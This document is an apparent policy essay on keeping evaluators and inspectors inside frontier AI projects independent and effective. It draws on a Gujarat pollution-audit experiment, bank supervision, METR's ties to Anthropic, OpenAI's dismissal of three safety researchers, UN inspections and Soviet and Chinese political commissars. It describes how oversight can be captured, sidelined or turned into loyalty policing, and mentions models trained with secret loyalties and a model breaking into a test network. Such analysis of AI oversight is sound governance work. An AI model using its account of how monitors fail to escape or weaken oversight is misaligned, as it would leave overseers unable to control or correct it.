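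### When the host is a classified state programme

In a state programme, evaluators would need security clearances, so the government would decide which of them could enter. It could exclude a critic by refusing a clearance or taking too long to grant one. The IAEA faces a milder version of this problem, since states must consent to the individual inspectors who visit them. A law could reduce the government's control by letting Congress or a joint project's members nominate evaluators, and by letting rejected nominees appeal to someone outside the programme.

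In a secret government programme, an evaluator who revealed redacted information could also face prison if it was classified, whereas breaking a confidentiality agreement with a company risks a lawsuit. METR could tell the public that Anthropic had removed most of its best evidence, but a government might classify the extent of the redactions, the evaluator's disagreement with them, or even the fact that an assessment had taken place. The right to disclose these things would have to be written into law before the evaluators started work.

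Compartments would limit what even cleared evaluators could find, because officials could decide that a safety evaluator had no need to know about a military use of the model. The model might have the most freedom to act in that use. The law would need to state that overseeing the project counts as a need to know, and require that any exceptions be reported to the cleared committee in Congress.

The public could still receive a limited answer if the evaluators had to publish one of three agreed statements every three months: that the programme meets its safety standard, that it doesn't, or that they lacked the access to tell. The statements would be somewhat like the pass and fail lights on the Trilateral Initiative's plutonium detectors, and the fixed schedule would prevent rivals from inferring anything from the timing. The third statement would matter most, because without it evaluators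 who lacked access would have to choose between a false reassurance and an accusation they couldn't support. The committee would receive the full report, including the evidence behind the statement. It would also need power over the programme's money or its next training run, since a classified programme has no customers or investors who could react to a bad result.

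## Keeping observers independent and making their findings count

An observer who can see everything may still write a report that is too reassuring, perhaps because the project chose and paid them, or because they have friends there, hope to work there or fear losing access. Some observers may be spying for their own governments. Even an accurate report helps only if the people who receive it act on it.

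### Auditors chosen and paid by the factories they audit

The strongest evidence on who should hire an auditor comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996 its High Court has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hires a private firm, which visits three times a year and reports its readings to the plant and the state regulator. Auditors could lose their licences for false reports and could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, when a proper one would typically have cost about $800, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

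Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test different terms. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to new rules for two years, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. Under the new rules, each plant had to accept an auditor picked at random and paid a flat $900 by a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, the fund raised the fee to $1,050 for the more accurate half of the auditors and cut it to $700 for the least accurate quarter.

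Late in the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of the plants that had hired their own auditors. In the table, "just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| | Plants that hired their own auditors | Plants under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Smoke particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
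| Smoke particle readings just below the limit, according to rechecks | 19% | 14% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, although auditors still reported too many readings just below the limit. Some audit firms worked under both the old and new rules at once, and they reported more honestly when the plant was not paying them, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

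Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and most came from the dirtiest plants. The estimate is sensitive to a few extremely high readings, and drops to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped. The dirtiest plants had good reason to respond, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for large violations. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. Honest reports might have changed little if the regulator had been weaker.

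Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other, because a plant could still bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody rechecked the readings, and an auditor hired by the plant would still profit from a reputation for leniency. According to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study, the regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012 but did not introduce them until January 2015.

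An AI regulator could copy the rechecks fairly easily. If an evaluator falsified ten test results and a second team reran a random 20% of all the tests, the second team would have an 89% chance of rerunning at least one of the falsified ones. But a second team can't recheck a judgement, such as whether a safety case is convincing, in the same way. Random assignment is also harder to copy, because only a handful of organisations can evaluate a frontier model, whereas 42 audit firms took part in the first year in Gujarat. If five organisations were qualified and one was chosen at random each year, the project would still get its favourite about one year in five.

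### Supervisors with a stake in the local economy

Observers may be lenient even when the host neither chooses nor pays them. Many American banks have a state charter, and by law state and federal supervisors take turns examining them, usually switching every 12 or 18 months. Both apply the same rules and rate the bank. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare how the two treated the same banks.

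Federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did. The gap was widest for ratings of bank management, where supervisors have the most discretion. State supervisors raised ratings more often, which partly undid the federal downgrades. They were especially lenient when local unemployment was high, apparently because they worried about the local economy. They also had less money and expertise than federal supervisors.

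States with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures. Leniency may not have caused all of those failures, since a weak economy can produce both lenient supervisors and failing banks. The abstract of the 2013 manuscript of *Inconsistent Regulators* states that inconsistent supervision makes regulation less effective, while the published version says only that it "may" do so.

A government that counts on an AGI project for growth or military strength, or members that receive a share of its profits, may be lenient for similar reasons. Members could reduce this problem by including observers from countries that would gain less from the project. These observers should work alongside the others rather than take turns with them. When a 1994 law introduced the rotation, many banks went from having both supervisors at once to one at a time, and Agarwal and colleagues found that supervision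 became more lenient.

They found no support for the idea that hopes of a job at a bank made state supervisors lenient. But their study compares state supervisors with federal ones, so it would miss a temptation that affected both equally. Charnock and colleagues suggest waiting periods before evaluators can join a company they assessed, and accept that these make evaluators harder to recruit. The problem would be worse at a dominant project. If it employed most of the field, a ban on joining it could end an evaluator's technical career, so the overseeing body would need to offer good long-term careers of its own.

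### Can METR check Anthropic?

Gyges argued in September 2026, partly from METR's own disclosures, that METR is too close to Anthropic to check it. METR had written that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the company under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

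Gyges counts METR's free use of AI companies' models as a form of payment and traces $10 million of METR's funding to a RAND programme financed by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving expected the money to reach METR but admits having no proof.

The remaining objections are that METR is small and that Anthropic can revoke METR's access. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, and Gyges thinks only a small fraction of them evaluate models. Anthropic employs thousands of people.

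METR's reports are some evidence against the charge that its ties make it lenient. In 2026 it twice said publicly that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support the company's conclusions about risk. A sceptic could reply that METR still agreed each time that the risk was low. Charnock and colleagues think excluding everyone with past connections to AI companies would be impractical, because few people have the necessary expertise. They prefer that evaluators disclose their connections and that colleagues who don't work at the company review the findings.

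The Gujarat experiment partly supports this view, since the same firms became more honest when their terms changed. But it did not test the effect of friendship, and auditors who spend three days a year at a plant are less likely to make friends there than evaluators who work in the next office. The arguments about METR's size and its revocable access are harder to answer, because they would apply even if everyone at METR were impartial.

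### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, published on 18 September 2026, sets five conditions. More than 100 people have signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Daniel Kokotajlo and a member of METR's policy staff, all signing in a personal capacity.

| Condition | What it requires | What it leaves open |
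|---|---|---|
| Independence | The company may not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make payment depend on its findings. The evaluator controls its reports and discloses conflicts of interest. | The company can still choose the evaluator |
| Different viewpoints | Several organisations with different expertise take part and can say where they disagree | The company can still drop the strictest one |
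| Transparency | Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, after a time-limited redaction process, and can speak directly to the board | Who settles disputes over redactions |
| Protection from retaliation | Evaluators have reasonable protection from lawsuits, and funding that survives an unwelcome report | Who provides the money |
| Access | Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees | How long the access lasts |

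These conditions would prevent some obvious abuses, but they are weaker than Gujarat's new rules, which stopped plants from choosing their own auditors. Neither Anthropic's arrangement with a single evaluator nor OpenAI's agreed scopes clearly meet all five conditions. Several signatories run organisations that could be hired for this kind of work. They have relevant experience, but also a financial interest in companies hiring more evaluators.

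The White House Accord requires even less. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not define who may assess a company or what counts as independence. A firm that helped design a company's safety controls could apparently then assess them. Desai's firm sells AI assessments and might benefit from stricter qualifications, but the Accord lacks these definitions regardless of that interest.

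### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Embedded evaluators depend on employees who will answer their questions. On 1 October 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which Balesni had also worked on. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

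OpenAI said its investigation found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also said it had found a pattern of misconduct. OpenAI gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the break-in.

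The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, in conversation but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied publicly that talking to METR was his job. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the company was still developing its policies during the investigation, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood.

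Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing material, kept his managers informed and believed senior leaders supported the work. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, she had been given access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and told the executive within minutes when she accidentally opened a sensitive message. All three deny leaking information to *The Information*, a news site that had reported on OpenAI's Astra model.

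Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers could be mistaken about its reasons. The three feared that the company would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but METR was among the four assessors OpenAI announced in November. The dismissals may still make other employees afraid to talk to evaluators, even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three. The researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, which would help regardless of which side is right.

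### Protecting employees who speak to observers

Whistleblower laws give employees only limited protection. California's SB 53 forbids AI developers to retaliate against certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. The protection applies when they tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. It does not cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR. Evaluators do not work for the developer, so they probably aren't protected either. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers promise in their contracts with evaluators not to sue them for good-faith work within the agreed scope.

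An AGI project's members could add embedded observers to the list of protected recipients. They could also require the project to get an outside panel's approval before dismissing anyone who has recently given information to an observer. The panel would need to see the evidence and decide quickly, because the person may be a real spy. While deciding, the panel could suspend the person's access to secrets but keep them on full pay.

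This protection would still cover only the conversation with the observer. The project should be able to dismiss an employee who published model weights and called it whistleblowing. Staff would need a written rule on what they could show observers and where. A simple rule would let them discuss anything relevant to safety inside the project's secure area, as long as nobody took documents out.

### UN weapons inspectors in Iraq

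Some observers also work for someone else. From 1991, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched for Iraq's banned weapons. It relied on experts lent by governments and on intelligence those governments supplied. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission as cover to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. Iraq had for years accused the inspectors of spying, and the reports gave other governments reason to believe it.

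The inspectors had already left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and the commission never returned. At the end of 1999 the Security Council replaced it with a new body whose inspectors were UN employees, but Iraq did not admit them until November 2002. The spying was only one cause of this gap. Iraq had obstructed inspectors before the reports of spying appeared, and it also wanted an end to sanctions. But the spying damaged the commission's claim to be neutral when the commission most needed support.

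UNSCOM could not have refused governments' help, because it needed their intelligence to find hidden weapons. A joint AGI project's inspectorate would have a similar problem if only a few national agencies had the right experts. The inspectorate could accept tips from governments but give them only its formal reports in return. It could also employ observers directly on long contracts, so that they did not depend on their home governments for promotion. Neither rule would stop a determined spy, and an observer independent of every foreign government could still answer to a political party.

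### Silicon Valley Bank and ignored warnings

The UN's new inspectors soon had the opposite problem. In March 2003 the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later, and their own searches found no such programme.

When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 open findings against it, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The supervisors had been planning to lower the bank's rating for its handling of interest-rate risk, one of the main causes of the failure. Before they finished, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion in a single day and the bank collapsed.

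These supervisors had legal powers that METR lacks, and they still didn't make the bank fix its problems in time. The number of findings is also a poor measure of danger, because a missing form and a fatal weakness each count as one. An AGI project's overseers could give each serious finding a deadline and set in advance the penalty for missing it, such as losing permission to give its models new powers. Evaluators could list the overdue findings in every public report, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Charnock and colleagues also want the developer to publish which recommendations it will adopt and how it plans to do so.

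Observers also need someone to turn to when the project's managers disagree with them. A board can act quickly and usually has access to the project's secrets, but it may share the managers' interest in continuing. A regulator has legal powers but may be slow. Members of a joint project can vote, although in the Intelsat-style proposal the United States could outvote all the others on most questions.

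Each step therefore needs a time limit. Suppose an observer raises a concern on the first day of a 29-day training run. If managers and then the board each have seven days to resolve it, an unresolved concern reaches the regulator on day 15, leaving two weeks to stop the run. With 30 days for each step, the run would end before the concern reached the board.

### When the project is the only one

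Most of these remedies become weaker when there is only one project, especially if it can replace its observers.

| Remedy | Problem at a dominant project | What could still work |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Evaluators who are not picked have no other frontier developer to assess, and may leave the field | Members run the draw and pay the others to recheck results |
| Pooled funding | A pool with one contributor is simply a fee | Members pay, or a law fixes the fee several years ahead |
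| Fixed terms | The project can keep an observer but withhold information | Someone outside the project decides on removals and refused requests |
| Several evaluators | The project can drop the harshest one each year | Members with different interests each appoint one |
| Protected disclosure | A dismissed employee has no comparable project to join | The law guarantees several years' pay, or reinstatement |
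| Escalation | The board and even the government may depend on the project's success | Concerns go to a body that controls money, chips or electricity |

A project can weaken its observers without corrupting them. If it employs four evaluators and replaces the strictest one every year, their reports will probably become gentler even if all the evaluators are honest. Staggered terms would slow this down. With five observers serving five-year terms and one seat opening each year, a project that gained control of appointments would need three years to choose a majority. Members might notice and object in that time, but the project's models could also become far more capable.

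A project that can remove all its observers at once needs a different safeguard that works after they have gone. Members could make such a removal automatically end the project's permission to train, as they could for a refused inspection, and require the whole membership and the public to be told within a day. But if the project already had all the chips it needed and its own power supply, the members could do little except publicize the removal.

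## Political commissars and party committees

A loyalty observer reports on, or enforces, an organisation's obedience to a party or leader. Communist parties have used such observers in armies since 1918, and the Chinese Communist Party also has them in companies. Like resident inspectors, they can work on site, read internal papers and talk to staff. The two jobs differ in who appoints the observers, what they watch, who receives their reports and on what grounds they can block an order.

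A government or founder could openly place observers in a dominant AGI project to monitor loyalty. Safety inspectors could also gradually take on this role, because they would already have the access it requires.

### The Red Army's commissars

After the 1917 revolution the Bolsheviks needed trained officers, but most of those available had served the tsar, so they paired each commander with a political commissar. Trotsky, who was in charge of the army, set out the rules in *Trotsky on the Role of Military Commissars* (1918). Commissars attended all the commanders' work, read the same dispatches and countersigned orders. An order from a Military Council, the group that led a large formation, was valid only if at least one commissar had signed it.

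A commissar's signature on an order meant only that the commissar believed it had a military purpose and not a counter-revolutionary one. A commissar who thought an order foolish could complain to the council above but could not stop it. The commander alone was responsible for a defeat.

This separated questions of loyalty and competence only on paper. A commissar could not see a commander's motives, and a sensible retreat can look like treason to someone who knows little about war. According to the Encyclopedia of Ukraine, commissars of this period usually lacked military competence but could veto a commander's orders, which professional officers resented.

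The Soviet leadership changed its mind about commissars five times between 1924 and 1942.

| Date | Change | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| From 1924 | Commissars come under the commander | Peace, and a growing number of officers trained by the new state |
| August 1937 | Commissars become co-commanders again | Stalin's purge of the officer corps |
| August 1940 | Single command returns | The costly war against Finland has just ended |
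| July 1941 | Commissars return | Germany invaded 24 days earlier |
| October 1942 | Abolition | German armies have reached Stalingrad and the Caucasus |

Defeat led to opposite decisions about commissars in 1941 and 1942. In the first weeks of the invasion whole armies collapsed, and Stalin feared that officers would surrender or retreat without permission. The decree of 16 July, reproduced in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Political Administration of the Red Army* (1941), made commissars and commanders equally responsible for carrying out military tasks. It also required commissars to check strictly that units obeyed the high command. The decree went further than Trotsky's order, under which commissars were not responsible for the outcome of a battle.

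By the autumn of 1942, the Red Army's main problem was how well its officers could fight. The decree abolishing commissars, in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Abolition of Military Commissars* (1942), explained that the post had grown out of distrust of the old officers, and that the new ones had proved their loyalty in battle. It added that keeping commissars could hinder command of the troops. The change also had a practical motive, as TIME's *No More Commissars* reported that it would supply thousands of officers to replace those killed that summer, since many commissars had learned to command.

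Political officers stayed in their units as deputy commanders with ordinary military ranks. They still ran political education and party work, but the commander was now responsible for everything, including politics. The 1940 reform, reproduced in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Commissars Converted into Political Deputies* (1940), had created the same kind of deputy but lasted only eleven months. The secret police kept their own officers in the army throughout the war, so abolishing the commissars did not end the surveillance.

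Russia has since revived the post. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Concerned About Army’s Loyalty, Putin Boosts Role of Political Commissars* says many officers and soldiers despise today's political officers, much as Soviet troops despised theirs, and warns that the revival could turn commanders against the government.

### Paired command in China's army

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) belongs to the Chinese Communist Party and has kept the paired system that the Soviet Union abandoned. At regiment level and above, a commander and a political commissar hold equal rank. The commander handles operations and training, while the commissar handles political education, personnel and discipline. Battalions and companies have political officers with similar duties.

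The unit's party committee has the final say on major questions. The commander and the commissar both sit on it, usually with the commissar as secretary and the commander as deputy. The committee decides collectively, and the two leaders carry out its decisions. In an emergency they can act first, but must then report to the committee and accept its judgement.

The committee makes it harder for the commander or the commissar to use the unit for a private purpose. But officers have a reason to please the commissar, who influences personnel decisions, and a commander who wants to act quickly may hesitate if the committee could later call the decision a mistake. The system also depends on the trustworthiness of the people who run it. Admiral Miao Hua headed the department in charge of the PLA's political work, which included overseeing the loyalty of everyone else in the military. He lost his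 post in an investigation that began in 2024, and the party expelled him in October 2025.

### Party organisations in Chinese companies

China's Company Law provides for Communist Party organisations in companies and requires companies to give them what they need to operate. The party's constitution requires a primary-level organisation, the party's lowest tier, wherever at least three full members work. The organisation's powers depend on who owns the company.

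The party committee has a leading role in a state-owned firm. It discusses major business decisions before the board votes on them, and it helps to select senior managers. From 2015 the party told state firms to write this role into their charters, and most listed ones soon did. Typical amendments require the board to hear the committee's opinion first, or make one person both party secretary and chair of the board. A small minority of private firms adopted similar clauses voluntarily.

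The party's constitution gives party organisations in private firms softer tasks, such as encouraging the company to obey the law and leading the trade union, but no vote on business decisions. The secretary is often a manager or even the owner, so the organisation is a weak check on management, but it gives the party a senior contact in the firm. Sixth Tone reports that entrepreneurs see a party organisation as recognition of their legitimacy, so some companies may want one for their own protection.

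Estimates of the share of private firms with party organisations vary widely. Asia Times reports that the party put it at 73% in 2017. It also reports that more than 92% of the 500 largest private firms had a party organisation, and that companies listed in mainland China have had to set one up since 2018. MacroPolo, using surveys by a party-led business federation, found that the share had grown under Xi Jinping but was still below half. Party organisations were common in the largest private firms and uncommon in foreign ones.

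Much of the gap probably comes from joint branches, each of which covers several small firms. The latest totals also suggest this. eHangzhou's *CPC membership reaches over 101 million* (2026) gives more than 5.43 million primary-level organisations at the end of 2025, up 3.4% in a year, but does not give the number in private firms. Chinascope's summary of the previous year's statistics lists 1.6 million in enterprises of all kinds and describes coverage as essentially complete. China has more than 50 million registered private companies, so even if all 1.6 million organisations belonged to private firms, only about 3% of those firms could have one of their own. Coverage can therefore be essentially complete only if it includes firms that share a branch or excludes firms with too few party members.

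The share of companies with party committees is also a poor measure of the party's influence. The Swedish National China Centre (2025) found that the party pressures businesses to align with its interests by emphasizing loyalty, but that its influence was less obvious in foreign-owned companies than in Chinese ones.

### One-per-cent shareholdings and AI developers

The state can also gain a presence inside a technology company by buying a very small stake with special rights, often called a "golden share". In 2021 a state-backed investor linked to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary. The stake gave the investor the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors, and it chose an official from the regulator. State-linked investors took similar stakes in subsidiaries of Weibo in 2020 and Alibaba in 2023.

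An ordinary shareholder with 1% would not get a board seat. The other two directors could outvote the official, but the official reads the board papers and represents the body that licenses the business. ByteDance has said that the arrangement concerns only its Chinese services. In an AGI project, the information the director gets might matter more than the vote. Foreign governments worry about this kind of access, and CSIS's *Unpacking Linkages Between the Chinese State and Private Firms* lists data security and the blurred line between civilian and military work among their concerns.

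ByteDance and Alibaba, two of China's leading AI developers, have party committees, as do Baidu and Tencent. Public documents rarely show whether these committees discuss training runs or model safety. Less is public about younger developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, and a party branch at either would not prove that officials review its research.

The state's control over model output is better documented. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and developers of services that could influence public opinion must submit to a security assessment. A known agency outside the companies enforces these published rules. A party committee's advice to a chief executive leaves no comparable record, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee supervises the company or only holds monthly study meetings.

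### Armies under political control

The best evidence on how political control affects an organisation comes from war, where failure is visible. *Explaining Military Effectiveness* (Talmadge, 2011) compares North with South Vietnam and Iran with Iraq. All four governments intervened heavily in their armies, and each pair was closely matched in other ways, such as wealth or type of regime, yet the armies fought very differently. Talmadge attributes this to how leaders handled promotions, training, command and the flow of information. Her later book, *The Dictator's Army* (Talmadge, 2015), links these choices to the threats leaders faced, above all the threat of a coup.

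North Vietnam's army had political officers in almost every unit and fought well. From 1952 every order needed their approval, down to the platoon level. This caused friction, and a few reliable reports describe commanders shooting their commissars. But as the war with the South escalated, the political officers lost their veto over combat decisions. The army promoted people who could fight, and according to one account, a recruit's three months of basic training included only about two weeks of politics.

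South Vietnam relied more on hidden informers. Under President Diem, a secret party called the Can Lao had cells at every level of the army, often unknown to the unit's commander. Some generals hesitated to plan operations with their own staffs. The informers told Diem what they thought he wanted to hear, and in 1959 and 1960 he still believed he was winning while his enemy grew stronger. Thieu, a later president, discouraged commanders from meeting one another, in case they plotted. In the first half of 1969, 66% of the army's combat battalions did no training.

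Political leaders made an exception for South Vietnam's 1st Division and let it promote and train on merit. Talmadge found that it fought about as well as North Vietnamese units. The contrast with the rest of the South Vietnamese army is the strongest part of her case, because culture, wealth and American aid can't explain it. North Vietnam offers a more limited lesson, because its senior officers were already party leaders and its political officers therefore had little disloyalty to look for. Political officers might have done more harm in an army whose government feared its own generals.

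A broader statistical study by Narang and Talmadge, summarised in Chicago Policy Review's *Healthy Civilian-Military Affairs*, points in a similar direction. They answered 13 questions about the armies in a century of wars between states and found that ideological training had no significant effect on who won. However, armies that excluded officers for reasons other than merit were about three times as likely to lose.

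### Coercion and initiative in the Red Army

*Fratricidal Coercion in Modern War* (Lyall and Zhukov, 2025) studies a harsher kind of observer, the secret police officers who looked for disloyal Soviet soldiers and could punish deserters without a trial. It counts the officers assigned to each of 1,048 Soviet divisions every month from June 1941 to May 1945, and compares divisions after allowing for differences between units, battles and months. The count deliberately leaves out political officers responsible for ideology, so the results are about armed enforcement and not about commissars.

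| Outcome in a division when the number of secret police officers doubled | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Missing in action | −1.4 |
| Taken prisoner | −0.2 |
| Deserted | −0.06 |
| Killed | +0.52 |
| Received a medal for bravery | −0.34 |

In an average division, this meant about two fewer soldiers missing each month and three more killed. Fear kept reluctant soldiers in place, as the secret police wanted, but it seems to have discouraged willing soldiers from doing more than they were told.

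Of two otherwise similar divisions near Leningrad, the 168th had 57 secret police officers and the 90th had one. In October 1941, prisoners made up 3.7% of the 168th's recorded losses and 20.2% of the 90th's, while deaths made up 33.9% of the 168th's losses and 18.9% of the 90th's. The 168th could still counter-attack and retreat in reasonable order, while the 90th nearly collapsed, so coercion clearly had some military benefit.

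The secret police sent more officers to units they expected to flee. This would tend to hide a deterrent effect, so the finding on flight is fairly convincing. The finding on medals is less secure, since unwilling soldiers would probably have won fewer medals anyway. But *Fighting for Tyranny* (Rozenas, Talibova and Zhukov, 2024) found the same combination by a different method. Soldiers from places with more prewar repression were less likely to shirk and more likely to fight to the death, but they won fewer decorations for bravery.

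Lyall and Zhukov also looked at 75 wars between 1939 and 2011. Countries that posted units behind their own troops to stop them retreating won 27.8% of their wars, while countries that did not won 37.3%. They don't treat this as proof that coercion causes defeat, since a losing army may turn to it in desperation.

An AGI project would threaten its staff with dismissal or prosecution, not execution, so the numbers don't carry over, but the trade-off between obedience and initiative might. A project needs its staff to simply obey some rules, such as one requiring two people to authorise any copying of the weights. It also needs engineers to report odd results that nobody asked about, and they are less likely to do so if they fear an observer's opinion of them.

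### Party committees and company performance

The case for party committees in companies is that someone must watch the managers. In a state-owned firm, no private owner loses money when executives overpay themselves or sell assets cheaply to friends. A committee that could read the board's papers could object.

Some Chinese research supports this. Ma Lianfu and colleagues reported in 2013 that listed state firms whose party committees were more involved in governance paid their executives less and had a smaller gap between executives' and workers' pay. These firms also employed more surplus staff. The committees may therefore have curbed managers' self-dealing while pursuing their own political aim of keeping people in work.

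In 2004, Eric Chang and Sonia Wong used survey answers to measure how much power local party committees had over decisions in listed companies. They found that firms with more powerful committees tended to perform worse. Any benefit from restraining managers and large shareholders was apparently smaller than the harm from political interference.

Neither study can establish what effect a committee has, because nobody assigned committees to firms at random. The party may be most involved in companies that were already overstaffed or in trouble. Profit is also the wrong measure if the party wanted employment or obedience. The more useful result for an AGI project is that an observer can stop one kind of abuse and introduce another, so members would need to check both the managers' losses and the observer's gains.

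### Commissars and safety inspectors compared

| Design choice | Red Army commissar under the 1918 order | Party committee in a Chinese state firm | Safety inspector in an AGI project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | The Soviet government and its military councils | The party level above | Members with different interests, or a regulator |
| What the observer watches | Officers' motives, diligence and spending | Whether the firm follows party policy | Models, tests, computing power and compliance with written limits |
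| Who receives reports | The superior military council | The party level above | All members and the regulator, with a summary for the public |
| Power to block | Could refuse an order only on suspicion of a counter-revolutionary motive | Discusses major decisions before the board does | Can pause work for a few days on stated safety grounds |
| Power over careers | Not part of the order, though commissars came to remove officers | Helps to choose senior managers | None |

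An inspector differs from a political commissar in the grounds for their judgments. An inspector judges technical facts that another expert can check, such as whether a model broke into a test network. A commissar judges loyalty, and nobody can rerun a test of whether an engineer is committed to the cause. The power to block work does not separate the two roles, since on paper Trotsky's commissar had less power to stop a bad plan than an inspector who can pause a training run.

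Even a safety inspector can legitimately have some concern with loyalty. Trotsky wanted to prevent conspiracies inside the army, and an AGI project's members have a similar reason to fear that its leaders will train a model to serve only those leaders. An inspector who searches the training records for such a secret loyalty is also checking obedience, but to a published rule that binds both leaders and staff. The same checks could also confirm to a ruler that the model obeys only him, so they protect members only if every member sees the results.

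### How an inspector could become a commissar

The change could begin with appointments. Under the Intelsat-style proposal for a joint project, the United States could choose every inspector if appointments needed only a simple majority. Inspectors who owe their posts to one government will learn which findings it welcomes. It would help to have several members make appointments and someone outside the project decide on removals, the same safeguards that keep evaluators independent. Inspectors loyal to one government can weaken a safety inspectorate, as captured evaluators can, but they can also use it against the staff.

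A leader could also arrange to see the reports first, or alone. The reports would then become flattering, as those of Diem's informers did, and nobody else could correct them. If all members receive the same text at the same time, an inspector can't shape it for one reader. Sensitive details can go to a smaller cleared group, as long as that group also includes more than one faction.

A wider remit would be harder to notice because it could sound reasonable. Members might ask inspectors to assess "safety culture", then whether staff support the project's mission, then who spoke against the last launch. Suppose a project has 1,000 employees, five of whom are planning to betray it. An observer who recognises four of the five, and wrongly suspects only 5% of the others, will report 54 people, about 50 of them loyal. Most of those 50 will probably be people who argue a lot, including some who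 would have warned of a real danger.

The remit should therefore list things an inspector can observe, such as tests, logs, permissions and broken rules, and forbid records of political opinions or private friendships. A separate security office should look for spies, acting on evidence of conduct and without access to what staff tell the inspectors. Los Alamos had strict security outside its laboratory and free discussion within it, which shows that a project can watch for leaks without policing every argument.

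Inspectors should have no say in hiring or promotion, even when the project's leaders ask for their advice. If engineers need an inspector's approval for promotion, they will treat every conversation with the inspector as a job interview. Inspectors should be able to report that someone broke a rule, but managers should decide the consequences, subject to an appeal.

Emergencies put all these rules at risk. The Soviet government brought back commissars within weeks of the German invasion, less than a year after declaring their work done. A project that discovers a spy or fears an attack may want inspectors to start reporting on loyalty at once. Members could require a two-thirds vote for any such extension of the inspectors' role, disclose its existence publicly, and let it lapse after 60 days unless they vote to renew it.

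AI would also make it much easier to monitor people's loyalty. The wartime Red Army had one secret police officer for every 1,376 soldiers, so the officers missed most of what soldiers said. An AGI project could have a model read every message its employees send and rate each employee's loyalty. The same monitoring could catch a thief copying the weights, which gives leaders a good excuse to install it. The members should decide what the model may look for, and an outside technician should be able to confirm that nobody has instructed it to assess employees' opinions.
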